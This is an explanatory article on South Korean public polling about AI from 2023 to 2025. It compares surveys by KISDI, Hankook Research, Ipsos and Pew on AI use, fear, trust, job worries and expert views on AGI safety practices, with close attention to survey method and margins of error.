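# South Korean public opinion and polling on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

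## Who polled Koreans about AI, and how many had used it

Since early 2023, South Korean ministries, research institutes, polling companies, business bodies and newspapers have polled the public about artificial intelligence (AI), asking whether people use it, whether they trust it, what they fear from it and how far the state should control it. This polling followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. Research on jobs came soon after, and *생성형 AI 이용현황 및 노동 대체 가능성에 대한 이용자 인식조사* (김, 2024) lists several studies of how generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) might change employment.

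The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, in December 2024, and the government published it as law in January 2025. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies to label what generative AI produces, according to *AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026), a report on AI-made pictures and video by the polling company Hankook Research (한국리서치). Operators of "high-impact" AI, for instance in medical care, hiring or lending, must also manage its risks and keep people in charge of it. None of these duties applied at the time of the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so respondents who gave a view on regulation had not lived under these rules.

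### The pollsters

The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, produces the most detailed official series on users. It has surveyed internet users every year since 2018 together with the communications regulator. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy, runs a separate yearly survey of internet use and also held an opinion survey on AI in 2024. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, surveyed 3,000 residents aged 14 to 79 in late 2024. Seven in ten were worried about privacy as AI spreads, according to Asia Business Daily's *70% of Our Citizens Concerned About Personal Data Invasion*.

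These agencies tend to ask about the subjects they oversee. The communications regulator asks about recommendation algorithms, and the privacy regulator asks about personal data. A worry can therefore look prominent in Korean polling partly because an agency had a reason to ask about it.

Outside government, Hankook Research has repeated a national survey on AI since 2023. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business group, ran an early poll on ChatGPT, and news outlets also commission surveys. Gallup Korea plays a smaller part than its place among the country's best-known pollsters might suggest.

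### Panels, quotas and the margin of error

Hankook Research publishes a full account of its method with its results. It surveys an online panel of people who have agreed to answer web surveys. The panel had about 870,000 members in April 2023, according to 한국리서치's *인공지능(AI)에 대한 인식과 인공지능이 우리 생활에 미치는 영향* (2023), and about 970,000 two years later. For each survey, the company sends invitations by text message and e-mail and collects answers until the sample matches the adult population by region, sex and age, a method called quota sampling.

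Samples never match the population perfectly, so pollsters weight the answers to correct for the difference. In 한국리서치's *인공지능에 대한 관심 및 발전 체감도, 미래 변화 인식에 대한 조사* (2024), 114 of the 1,000 respondents were aged 18 to 29, but a sample that matched the population would have had 159. Each of them therefore counted as about 1.4 people in the results. If these respondents were unusual for their age group, the weighting increased their effect on the overall results.

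The response rate, the share of invited people who completed the survey, was 16.0% in April 2023 and 12.7% that November, according to 한국리서치's *인공지능에 대한 인식과 전망* (2024). It fell to 2.8% in 한국리서치's *2025 인공지능 인식조사* (2025).

| Hankook Research survey | Invited | Began | Completed | Completed, as share of invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–24 April 2023 | 6,251 | 1,162 | 1,000 | 16.0% |
| 10–13 November 2023 | 7,883 | 1,337 | 1,000 | 12.7% |
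| 27 June–1 July 2024 | 42,058 | 1,433 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 35,245 | 2,107 | 1,000 | 2.8% |

Part of the drop in the response rate may come from how the survey was run. A quota survey closes once it has its thousand answers, so a company that sends more invitations at the start will record a lower rate even if people are as willing to answer as before. In 2025 more than half of those who began did not finish, perhaps because the quota for their group was already full. Even so, 2.8% of a pool of volunteers is a very small part of the country, and people who answer a web survey within a few days are probably more at ease online than the average Korean, which matters in a survey about AI.

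Pollsters usually print a margin of error beside such results: the range within which chance alone would move them. It is widest for a result of 50%, and at the customary 95% level of confidence the formula is then

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n)

where n is the number of respondents, 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that take in 95% of a normal distribution. For n = 1,000 the square root is about 0.0158, and the margin comes to ±3.1 percentage points. For n = 26,860 it comes to ±0.6. That second number is the size of a survey on AI and jobs which The Poll, a blockchain-based polling company, held in spring 2023, according to KED Global's *Some 60% of S.Koreans think AI will take away jobs* (2023).

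All this holds only for a random sample. Hankook Research gives its margin of ±3.1 points "assuming random sampling", but its sample is a quota sample of volunteers. Other reports are less careful, or at least less clear. *챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'* (안 and 최, October 2026) reported a poll of 802 adults for the news site iNews24 with a margin of ±3.5 points, and added that the pollster had picked the sample at random from an online panel. A random sample from a panel gives a margin of error only for that panel's members.

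A larger sample narrows a survey's margin of error but does not correct the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to take part. Suppose exactly half of a population worries about AI, and the worried are one and a half times as likely as the rest to answer an opt-in survey. There would be 150 worried respondents for every 100 others, so the survey would report that 60% are worried. With 1,000 respondents, the reported margin of error would give a range of 56.9% to 63.1%. With 26,860, the range would be 59.4% to 60.6%. Both ranges exclude the true figure of 50%.

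### Two figures for 2023

Polls gave inconsistent figures for how many South Koreans had used AI. The Chamber of Commerce polled 1,016 adults in their twenties to sixties from 22 to 28 February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. According to Asia Business Daily's *1 in 3 Koreans "Have Used ChatGPT"*, 35.8% had used it at least once, including 30.2% who had tried it once or twice out of curiosity and 5.6% who used it often. The share who had used it was 29.2% in the oldest generation and 40% or slightly more in the two younger ones.

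Asia Business Daily's *From Job Seeker Support Companies to Competitor Analysis with Ease* reported that more than one in three Koreans had already used ChatGPT and that the chatbot was now part of citizens' daily lives. The second claim was exaggerated, since the Chamber's own breakdown showed that only about one respondent in eighteen was a frequent user. The headline was just as generous about trust, reporting that 90% rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness "average or higher" when 26.5% had said they trusted its results and 62.1% had chosen "average". ChatGPT was only three months old, and people who chose "average" may well have had no firm opinion, so 26.5% is the safer figure to quote for trust.

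KISDI, for its part, put use of generative AI at 12.3% for 2023, as Financial News' *1 in 4 Citizens Use Generative AI, Paid Users Increase 7-Fold* (2025) reported when the next year's results came out. The gap is 23.5 points. Chance cannot account for it, and the obvious differences between the two surveys only make it harder to explain:

- **Dates.** KISDI did its 2024 fieldwork between September and November, according to AI Matters' *2024 Intelligent Information Society User Panel Survey* (which credits the survey to the wrong ministry). If the 2023 round also fell in autumn, KISDI asked at least half a year after the Chamber, when more people had had time to try.
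- **Wording.** "Generative AI" takes in ChatGPT and all its rivals, so its figure ought to be the higher one.
- **Age.** In 2024 KISDI's range was 15 to 69. If it was the same in 2023, the main difference is a few teenagers, who would hardly pull the number down by two thirds.
- **Sample.** KISDI questions only people who go online every day, which should again push use up.

The remaining possible explanations are who ended up in the Chamber's sample and how people understood the question. The Chamber may have reached an unusually curious group in a month when ChatGPT was all over the news. It also offered the answer "once or twice out of curiosity", which counted even slight use. By autumn, someone who had typed two questions into ChatGPT in February might not have thought of that as experience with "generative AI", or might not have known the term. These explanations are guesses. The case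 for KISDI's figure is stronger because a second official survey produced a much closer result. The science ministry's internet survey put generative AI use at 17.6% for 2023 and 33.3% for 2024, according to The Hans India's *Generative AI users in South Korea nearly double in 2024*.

The two official series do not agree exactly either. KISDI's figure was 24.0% for 2024 and 38.9% for 2025, the latter reported by Son, a journalist at the technology news site DigitalToday. The ministry's figure for 2025 was 44.5%, according to DigitalToday. The ministry's figure has been higher than KISDI's every year, even though its survey covers household members aged three and over, and including small children and the very old would be expected to lower the result. Both series roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the growth is more certain than the level.

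| Survey | Time | Respondents | What they had used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce | February 2023 | 1,016 adults, twenties to sixties | ChatGPT | 35.8% |
| KISDI | 2023 | Daily internet users | Generative AI | 12.3% |
| Science ministry | 2023 | Household members aged 3 and over | Generative AI | 17.6% |
| KISDI | 2024 | 4,420 daily internet users aged 15–69 | Generative AI | 24.0% |
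| Science ministry | 2024 | Household members aged 3 and over | Generative AI | 33.3% |
| KISDI | 2025 | 4,324 smartphone and internet users aged 18–72 | Generative AI | 38.9% |
| Science ministry | 2025 | Household members aged 3 and over | Generative AI | 44.5% |

Reported use depends heavily on whether a survey asks about "AI services" or generative AI. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 67.0% of respondents had experienced "AI services" in areas such as housing, transport and education, while 44.5% had used generative AI. That 22.5-point difference within a single survey is almost as large as the gap between the Chamber and KISDI. Asia Business Daily's *Three Out of Four Use AI* reports that the commercial pollster Consumer Insight surveyed 3,148 mobile phone users aged 14 and over in late 2025 and found that 74% had used an AI service. This is far above KISDI's 38.9% for the same year but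 consistent with the ministry's 67.0%, which also covers AI services.

Gallup Korea's yearly smartphone survey had no question on AI until 2026, according to *삼성전자, 국민이 뽑은 AI 기업 1위…구글·오픈AI 앞서* (박, 2026), so it has no data on AI for 2023 to 2025. The question it added in 2026 was about companies, not risk. Between 23 May and 11 June 2026, Gallup Korea asked 1,700 people aged 13 and over, across the country except Jeju, which company was furthest ahead in AI technology. Samsung Electronics led with 37%, followed by Google with 15% and the Korean search company Naver with 6.6%. OpenAI got 6.3%, a few months before the iNews24 poll found that ChatGPT was the most widely used service. 박 reported that people in the industry credited Samsung's lead to its "Galaxy AI" phones and its AI household appliances. If they are right, many Koreans who hear "AI" in a survey question think of a phone or a refrigerator,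 and their answers to general questions about the benefits or dangers of AI will partly reflect that.

### The KISDI panel

KISDI's Intelligent Information Society User Panel Survey is the best single record of how use and worry moved together. Unlike Hankook Research's pool of volunteers, its panel is a group of people surveyed again every year. In 2024 it covered 4,420 smartphone owners aged 15 to 69 who went online at least once a day, from all 17 provinces and large cities. In 2025 it covered 4,324 people aged 18 to 72. Both ends of the age range had moved up by three years, as would happen if KISDI were following a group it had recruited three years earlier. The jump to 38.9% came even though the 2025 survey left out minors, who are likely to use AI a good deal.

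As generative AI spread, the share who had paid for a subscription rose from 0.9% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2024, and users' average daily time on it rose from 41.0 minutes in 2023 to 45.9 in 2024 and 49.6 in 2025. In 2024, the most common reason for using it was to search for information efficiently (87.9%), but 69.5% also said they wanted someone to talk to. More people stayed away because they thought generative AI required too much knowledge (65.2%) than because they feared their personal information would leak (58.9%).

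On the harm that generative AI might do, Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Paid Subscriptions Increase Sevenfold Year-on-Year, Usage Becomes More Diverse* gave this order for 2024:

| Worry about generative AI, 2024 | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| Job replacement | 60.9% |
| Decline in creativity | 60.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 58.8% |
| Criminal misuse | 58.7% |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could express concern about several things and didn't have to name their greatest fear. Job loss had the highest share, but it was only 2.2 points above the lowest. It is therefore better to report that about six in ten people were concerned about each item than that job loss was Koreans' top concern about generative AI.

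A year later the worries had grown. Concern about false information rose most, by 9.6 points, followed by criminal misuse (9.0) and content that people cannot tell to be true or false (8.9). Concern about jobs, creativity, copyright and biased output rose by less. Son reports the increases but not the new levels. Adding the increase to the 2024 figure would put concern about criminal misuse at nearly 68%. Concern about jobs grew by a smaller, unstated amount, so the 2024 ranking may have changed. Use rose by almost 15 points over the same year. Greater familiarity did not make the panel as a whole less worried, though the published totals cannot show whether the new users were the ones who became more worried.

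KISDI also asks about an older kind of AI, the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on web portals and YouTube. In 2023 the leading concern was "value bias", at 49.9% for portals and 51.0% for YouTube. In 2024 it was exposure to illegal information for portals, at 47.4%, and leaks of personal information for YouTube, at 48.2%. Both leading figures were lower than the year before, so the change does not by itself show growing alarm. Concern about value bias must have fallen by at least 2.5 points for portals and 2.8 for YouTube. Most people also agreed that the service suited their tastes, with 72.1% for portals and 71.3% for YouTube.

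The demand for openness, by contrast, grew every year. In 2024, 69.8% said providers of such recommendations had an ethical responsibility to disclose the criteria their algorithms use to select content. That was 7 points more than in 2023 and 16 more than in 2022, and the share rose to 79.3% in 2025. These figures concern feeds and video suggestions, not ChatGPT. For generative AI, the most common request in 2025 was for internal checks and reporting procedures against output that violates other people's personal rights (81.3%).

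In the same round, 75.4% saw a need for the government to intervene in generative AI services when they run counter to the public interest. Including that condition in the question makes it hard to answer no. The science ministry's 2024 opinion survey asked whether regulation or innovation was more important, and 55% chose innovation, according to 매일경제's *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*.

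## Fear, hope and trust in repeated national surveys

While KISDI asks about particular harms, such as job loss or leaked data, Hankook Research has asked more broadly how AI makes people feel. It put the same questions to 1,000 adults in April 2023, June 2024 and June 2025. In November 2023 it also surveyed 1,000 people with a different questionnaire, mostly about trust and AI's effects on society.

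### Six emotions

In April 2023, 한국리서치 asked people how strongly they felt each of six emotions about recent advances in AI. Curiosity was the most common, with 81% feeling it "very much" or "to some extent". By the same measure, 77% felt expectation (looking forward to something), 60% suspicion, 58% fear, 37% closeness and 34% hostility.

Respondents rated each emotion separately, so they could report both hope and fear. The 77% who reported hope and the 58% who reported fear add up to 135%, so at least 35% of respondents must have reported both. The share could be as high as 58%, if everyone who reported fear also reported hope. The company did not publish the overlap, so it is unclear from its tables whether a majority felt both.

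Hope and fear also went together across groups. Among people who noticed AI's progress in their daily lives, 83% felt expectation and 63% felt fear, compared with 64% and 49% among everyone else. In its 2025 report, 한국리서치 attributed this to people close to the technology learning more about both its good and bad sides. 한국리서치 also found that in June 2025 women reported slightly more expectation than men (80% against 77%) and much more fear (66% against 54%). Political leaning hardly mattered, with fear at 61% among progressives and 60% among conservatives in April 2023.

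Most of these feelings were mild. In April 2023, 12% felt fear "very much" and 46% felt it "to some extent". For expectation, the figures were 15% and 62%.

In the same survey, 61% thought AI was having a positive effect on society, 31% thought the effect was neither positive nor negative, and 8% thought it was negative. At least half of all respondents therefore felt some fear of AI without thinking it was harming society. Respondents were judging AI's current effect, and people can approve of what a technology does now while fearing what it may become.

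### Trust by task in November 2023

In November 2023 Hankook Research described six tasks and asked people whether they would trust the results if AI did the work. 한국리서치 found majority trust for all six, with large differences by age on four of them:

| What the AI would do | All adults who would trust it | Aged 18–29 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up account books | 82% | 81% | 83% |
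| Referee sports matches | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Decide on investments | 66% | 55% | 70% |
| Diagnose patients and operate on them | 65% | 55% | 73% |
| Write academic papers | 64% | 51% | 72% |
| Decide court cases and write the judgments | 58% | 48% | 65% |

Trust was highest for bookkeeping and refereeing, where the rules are fixed and other people can check the result. It was lowest for court judgments, which 33% said they would not trust.

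Older people trusted AI more in medicine, law, finance and research, though they had used it far less. Among those aged 60 and over, 40% had used an AI service, compared with 85% of those under 30. The gap was wider for conversational AI such as ChatGPT, at 17% compared with 69%. Older people were not more trusting when asked about account books and referees, which suggests that the difference did not come from a general habit of giving favourable answers. Perhaps younger people trusted AI less because they had seen chatbots make mistakes. Older people may also have been comparing AI with doctors and judges they had met. Neither explanation can be tested, because the published tables do not break trust down by use.

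The levels of trust should also be read with caution. Few respondents can have encountered an AI surgeon or an AI judge, so they had to imagine one. The company also offered no middle answer, only "don't know". In the Chamber of Commerce's earlier question on trust in ChatGPT, which included "average" as an answer, most people chose it. The share who would trust an academic paper written by AI, 64%, might have been much lower if respondents had been given that option.

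The same survey came closest in the series to asking about dangerous machines. It asked people whether they agreed that physical threats, such as attacks, would be possible if AI became aggressive. Overall, 79% agreed and 15% disagreed, with agreement at 61% among people under 30 and 85% among those aged 60 and over. Because the statement is conditional, someone who thinks an aggressive AI will never exist could still agree. It was one of eleven statements about AI's good and bad effects, and a majority agreed with every one. Physical threat ranked ninth, behind easier access to information (90%) and privacy violations through security flaws (87%). Asked to name the most urgent problem, 17% chose physical threat.

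The company also asked whether people viewed a future with AI in common use positively or negatively, and 76% chose positive and 24% negative. Both figures are about 15 points higher than for the April question about society, which also let people say they saw neither kind of effect, as 31% did. The April question was about the present rather than the future, but much of the apparent rise in pessimism from 8% to 24% probably comes from the lack of a middle option.

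### The trend to June 2025

Hankook Research (한국리서치) repeated the April 2023 questionnaire in June 2024 and June 2025. It had also asked some of the questions in January 2020. The figures below come from its trend report.

| Share who feel, think or agree | Jan 2020 | Apr 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | – | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Expectation | – | 77% | 82% | 79% |
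| Suspicion | – | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| Fear | – | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| Closeness | – | 37% | 45% | 47% |
| Hostility | – | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| AI has a positive effect on my life | – | 39% | 50% | 52% |
| AI has a positive effect on society | – | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| AI will benefit humanity | 87% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| AI will drive Korea's economic growth | 85% | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| AI will raise the quality of life | 84% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
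| AI will make privacy violations worse | – | 72% | 71% | 77% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 70% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| AI will weaken human abilities | – | 53% | 52% | 59% |

The company did not repeat the November 2023 questions on trust, the eleven effects or the outlook for the future in either June survey, so there is no trend data on trust by task. November's results also can't be combined with those of the other surveys to form a trend. In April 2023, 68% agreed that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, and in November 80% agreed that it would deepen inequality. But the November statement included a reason, unequal access to information, and people agree more readily with a statement that includes a reason.

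To judge the changes, suppose for the moment that each survey was a random sample of 1,000. Chance alone could then move the difference between two surveys by up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

Fear, suspicion and hostility all moved by less than that over the two years, while closeness rose by 10 points, the share who saw a positive effect on society by 9, and the share who saw one on their own lives by 13. Worries about privacy and the weakening of human abilities also grew clearly between June 2024 and June 2025, by 6 and 7 points respectively.

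The fall in optimism after 2020 is partly due to a change in the questionnaire. In 2020 people had to agree or disagree, while later surveys also offered "don't know". In April 2023, 78% agreed that AI will benefit humanity and 4% chose "don't know". Excluding that 4% raises agreement to about 81%, still 6 points below the 2020 figure.

It is unclear how fear of AI varies with age. In 한국리서치's June 2025 survey, fear was lowest among people under 30, at 46%, and highest among people in their fifties and those aged 70 and over, at 66%. The company suggested that young people fear AI less because they use it. This explanation is uncertain because the company also found that people who noticed AI in their daily lives were more afraid than those who did not (62% against 53%), and young people noticed it most. A year earlier, it had found fear at 56% among people under 30 and 50% among those in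 their thirties. The fall from 56% to 46% among people under 30 could be chance, since the two surveys included only 114 and 148 respondents in that age group.

### Whether the respondents changed

These comparisons assume that the surveys reached similar people each time. The completion rate fell from 16.0% in April 2023 to under 3% in both June surveys. That fall alone does not make the later results wrong, but the trend could be misleading if the people who answered in 2024 differed from those who answered in 2023 in ways that weighting for age, sex and region does not correct.

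The timing gives some reason to suspect that a change in the sample contributed to these increases. Closeness rose by 8 points between April 2023 and June 2024, when the completion rate fell sharply, but by only 2 points in the following year, when the rate barely moved. The share who saw a positive effect on their own lives rose by 11 points and then by 2. Either a sample that had become keener on AI or the spread of ChatGPT in the country could explain this pattern.

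A rough check is possible, because the company asked people whether they noticed AI's progress in daily life. That share rose from 68.8% to 78.2% between April 2023 and June 2024. Suppose the whole increase came from a change in who answered. In June 2024, 60% of those who noticed AI saw a positive effect on their own lives, against 13% of the rest. With the April 2023 mix of respondents, the overall result would have been

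0.688 × 60% + 0.312 × 13% ≈ 45%.

That is below the published 50% but above the 39% of April 2023. The same calculation for June 2025 gives 49%, compared with the published 52%. Most of the rise over the two years remains, but this check covers only one trait, and respondents may also have changed in ways that nobody measured.

The company also changed its age groups. In 2023 it used a single quota for everyone aged 60 and over, which it could fill largely with people in their sixties. From 2024 it weighted people aged 70 and over separately. They were the most positive age group about AI's effect on society in June 2024, at 78%, so some of the rise from 61% to 66% may come from weighting them properly.

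The panel also appears more likely than the general population to have used AI. In November 2023, 36% of respondents had used conversational AI, about twice the higher of that year's two official figures for generative AI use. Since people who notice AI report more hope and more fear, such a panel would tend to overstate the levels of both.

The June 2024 and June 2025 surveys are the safest to compare because their questions, age groups and completion rates were all nearly the same. Between them, fear held steady while worry about privacy and human abilities grew. KISDI's panel also grew more worried over that year. It is less certain that fear has been steady since 2023, because a change in respondents could have hidden a real rise or fall.

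### "Nervous", "afraid" and "concerned"

The international polling company Ipsos surveyed 22,816 people aged 16 to 74 in 31 countries in May and June 2023, a few weeks after Hankook Research's first survey. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes the Korean results. In Korea, 44% agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous", compared with 52% across all the countries. Only Japan and Poland had lower figures. Among Koreans, 76% also said such products excited them, and 66% saw more benefits than drawbacks in them.

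The Asia Business Daily's *Technology That Will Change Daily Life* (2024) reported in its headline that 44% of Koreans "are afraid", and gave the survey statement as "I am afraid of AI products or services". Stanford's English wording uses "nervous", which is milder and does not support the headline, although Koreans presumably answered in Korean and may have seen a word closer to the newspaper's. The newspaper also reported a 13-point rise "from the previous year", but Ipsos (2024) put the gap between the two surveys at 18 months.

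Over those 18 months, nervousness in Korea rose by 13 points, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 4. Buaya (2024) reported in *APAC divided on the AI revolution* that excitement was still high a year later, at 73%. In 2023, only 40% of Koreans trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, about 10 points below the average for the 31 countries.

In the same spring, 44% of Koreans told Ipsos that AI products and services made them nervous, but 58% reported the stronger feeling of fear when Hankook Research asked about the recent development of AI technology. The gap may reflect the different questions, since someone could be relaxed about a translation app and still fear where the technology is going.

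The American Pew Research Center took a third approach in early 2025, asking national samples in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 16% of South Koreans were more concerned, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Another 22% were more excited, and 61% were equally concerned and excited, the highest share of any country. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the 25-country medians as 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both.

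| Survey and question | Positive answer | Negative answer | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hankook Research, April 2023: emotions, rated separately | 77% expectation | 58% fear | Does not apply |
| Ipsos, May–June 2023: statements, rated separately | 76% excited | 44% nervous | Does not apply |
| Hankook Research, November 2023: view of a future with AI | 76% positive | 24% negative | Not offered |
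| Hankook Research, June 2025: effect on society | 70% positive | 7% negative | 23% neither |
| Hankook Research, June 2025: emotions, rated separately | 79% expectation | 60% fear | Does not apply |
| Pew, spring 2025: balance of feelings | 22% more excited | 16% more concerned | 61% equally both |

Hankook Research's 60% for fear and Pew's 16% for concern can both be right because the surveys count mixed feelings differently. Hankook Research counts someone with strong hope and slight fear under both expectation and fear, while Pew counts that person as more excited than concerned. Someone who feels both equally is in both of Hankook Research's totals but in Pew's middle group. If that middle group is added to each side, 83% of Koreans were at least as excited as concerned and 77% were at least as concerned as excited, which is much closer to Hankook Research's totals. In June 2025, 19%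 of Hankook Research's respondents felt expectation "very much" and 12% felt fear "very much", which is similar to the shares Pew counted as more excited and more concerned.

A newspaper could therefore cite a respectable source to report either that most Koreans fear AI or that Koreans are the least worried people in the survey. The list of emotions better measures how common a feeling is, while Pew's question better measures which feeling is stronger. But some people who chose Pew's middle answer, "equally", probably had no real opinion rather than mixed feelings. In the same survey, 21% of South Koreans had heard or read nothing at all about AI, yet only 1% gave no answer to the question about feelings.

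That 21% is also a sign of how unusual online panels are. In November 2023, more than a year earlier, only 2% of Hankook Research's respondents said they did not know about AI, and 66% said they knew it well. The two companies worded the answers differently, but hardly enough to produce such a gap. This difference in awareness also affects the balance of opinion. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little, according to Poushter and colleagues.

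### Loss of control and human survival

None of Hankook Research's four questionnaires covered the possibility that humans might lose control of AI or that AI might wipe out humanity. Neither did the Ipsos statements in Stanford's report or the AI questions that Pew released in October 2025. These surveys don't specify what respondents feared, so respondents may have been thinking of anything from fraud to extinction.

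Korean experts did get such questions in 2024. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024) reports a survey of 96 of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. 정 conducted it for the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state institute. Asked to choose the greatest threat to human survival from a list of five, 51.0% chose climate change, 27.1% nuclear war, 10.4% AGI, 6.3% pandemics and 5.2% an asteroid strike. Each expert could choose only one, so the 10.4% leaves out anyone who considered AGI a serious threat but another threat greater.

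On a seven-point scale, 47.9% of the experts expected more benefit than risk from AGI, 28.1% expected more risk than benefit, and 24.0% expected an even balance. Each expert could choose up to three reasons for the risk. Loss of control was the most common at 20.7%, compared with 13.5% for false information and the manipulation of opinion and 5.6% for effects on the labour market. These figures appear to be shares of all choices, not of experts. If most experts made three choices, more than half of them named loss of control.

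정 also asked how far the experts agreed with safety practices for companies that develop AGI, and compared the answers with those of experts abroad. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Koreans supported testing models for dangerous capabilities almost as strongly as the foreign group did (1.66 against 1.88), but were much cooler towards measures that would slow development:

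| Practice | Korean experts | Foreign experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training a model once it shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| Have a large share of staff work on safety instead of capabilities | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| Register large training runs with the authorities | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Increase computing power and data only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
| Do not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

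National attitudes may explain only part of the gap, because the two groups also had different kinds of members. The Korean group was made up of AI developers and people who study AI law and institutions. The foreign group included AI company staff, civil society representatives, and academics from centres that study AI safety and regulation, such as Cambridge's centre for existential risk.

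## Worry about losing jobs to AI

Korean survey questions about jobs are more specific than those about fear because they concern a particular harm, but the results still vary widely. About 35% of South Koreans felt threatened in one well-known survey, and 78% did in another. Both figures have circulated as the share who think AI might take their job, though most of the gap comes from differences in the questions.

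### The number of jobs and one's own job

The first and largest survey was by The Poll, which questioned 26,860 people from 28 March to 3 April 2023. According to KED Global, 59.3% believed AI would reduce the number of jobs and 21.1% believed AI would increase the number. KED Global described the first group as "concerned", but The Poll had asked for a prediction, and people can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it. The question was also about the total number of jobs, so someone who thought AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed had no reason to predict a decrease.

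In November 2023, Hankook Research (한국리서치) asked 685 working people whether there was a possibility that AI would replace their job in the future. 78% said yes, 20% said no and 2% were unsure. The strongest of the four answers, "very much so", was the most common, at 41%. That is unusual for this company's surveys, where most feelings about AI are mild.

In the same questionnaire, 85% of all 1,000 adults agreed with a general statement that AI will replace labour and human beings will lose their place. Among working people, the figure was about 86% (the average of the results for regular employees, temporary employees and the self-employed), 8 points higher than the share who said AI might replace their own job. But only about 34% of working people agreed strongly with the general statement, while 41% gave the strongest answer about their own job. This may be because the question about their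 own job used the word "possibility", and people can be certain that something is possible even if it seems remote.

When respondents had to pick the one problem society should prepare for first, 32% chose the replacement of human labour, 20% chose hacking and only 9% chose growing inequality. In October 2025, a survey for Gapjil 119, a civic group that campaigns against workplace abuse, found that 77.9% of respondents feared more inequality. That was close to the 80% who agreed with a differently worded statement from Hankook Research in November 2023.

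### Skills in ten countries

Yoon (2024), in the Korea Herald article *Will AI steal my job?*, reported that 35.4% of South Koreans surveyed agreed that AI and other new technologies could threaten their jobs. The polling company YouGov ran the survey online for a group of universities and the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research institute. It covered 21,862 people in ten countries, including 2,004 South Koreans.

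*A Comparative Study of Citizen Perceptions of Societal Challenges in Welfare States* (Shin, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey question about a narrower concern than losing jobs to AI. It asked about the concern that technology may make "my work skills obsolete" in the future, without mentioning AI or job loss. A translator whose skills go out of date, for example, might learn new ones and stay employed. The survey also asked whether AI or robots would cause job losses, but the published tables omit that question.

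A second question in the survey did mention AI, asking how worried people were about automation, including AI. The table sets the two side by side:

| Country | Agree that technology may make their work skills obsolete | "Worried" or "very worried" about automation, including AI |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 39.1% | 48.2% |
| South Korea | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| United States | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| Poland | 32.5% | 39.8% |
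| Norway | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| United Kingdom | 28.3% | 39.7% |
| Finland | 24.1% | 37.7% |
| Germany | 21.1% | 45.5% |
| Sweden | 20.1% | 39.9% |
| Denmark | 18.3% | 41.0% |
| All ten | 29.0% | 42.5% |

Koreans ranked second in worry about their own skills, but their half-point lead over the United States is far too small to be meaningful. Their concern was not especially strong either, since 7.3% agreed strongly, slightly below the ten-country figure of 7.8%. Korea was exactly average in worry about automation in general. Koreans therefore stand out for worrying about their own skills, unlike Germans, who worry about automation but feel fairly safe themselves.

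One explanation is that Koreans lack confidence in their digital skills. Only 56.9% thought they had enough for their job, the second-lowest share after Poland. Yoon reports that the researchers think Koreans underestimate themselves, since 15.6% regularly used generative AI at work, more than in any other country surveyed. In *디지털전환과 인공지능(AI) 기술에 관한 인식과 태도에 대한 10개국 비교*, an article on the same survey, Cheong and Shin (2024) also describe Koreans' digital ability as relatively strong. They say the anxiety could drive growth but warn that it could also push people into costly competition to improve their skills.

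Low confidence does not fully explain the worry. Danes, at 57.5%, were hardly more confident than Koreans but were the least worried of all. Within Korea, 64.5% of people aged 18 to 34 felt skilled enough for their work, compared with 49.5% of those aged 55 and over, but the younger group was more worried about its skills. Dislike of the technology does not explain the worry either, since Koreans were by far the most comfortable with generative AI at work, at 50.5% against 28.9% across the ten countries.

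### From 35% to 78%

From 26 July to 2 August 2024, Hankook Research (한국리서치) asked 1,000 workers aged 20 to 64 whether they had ever worried that not using AI well would make them fall behind or get poor evaluations. It found that 5% worried often, 30% worried from time to time and another 44% had worried at least once. A news report could therefore say that 78% had worried about this (the shares are rounded) or that about 35% worried with any regularity.

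This result matches the other two surveys only by coincidence, because the question was about keeping up with colleagues and competitors who use AI better. But it shows how much a poll's result depends on the cutoff the pollster chooses.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Middle answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Poll, spring 2023 | 26,860 people | Will AI reduce or increase the number of jobs? | Not reported | 59.3% reduce |
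| Hankook Research, November 2023 | 685 working people | Is it possible that AI will replace your job? | None | 78% yes |
| Hankook Research, November 2023 | 1,000 adults | AI will replace labour and people will lose their place | None | 85% agree |
| Ten-country survey, published 2024 | 2,004 adults | Technology may make my work skills obsolete | "Neither" | 35.5% agree |
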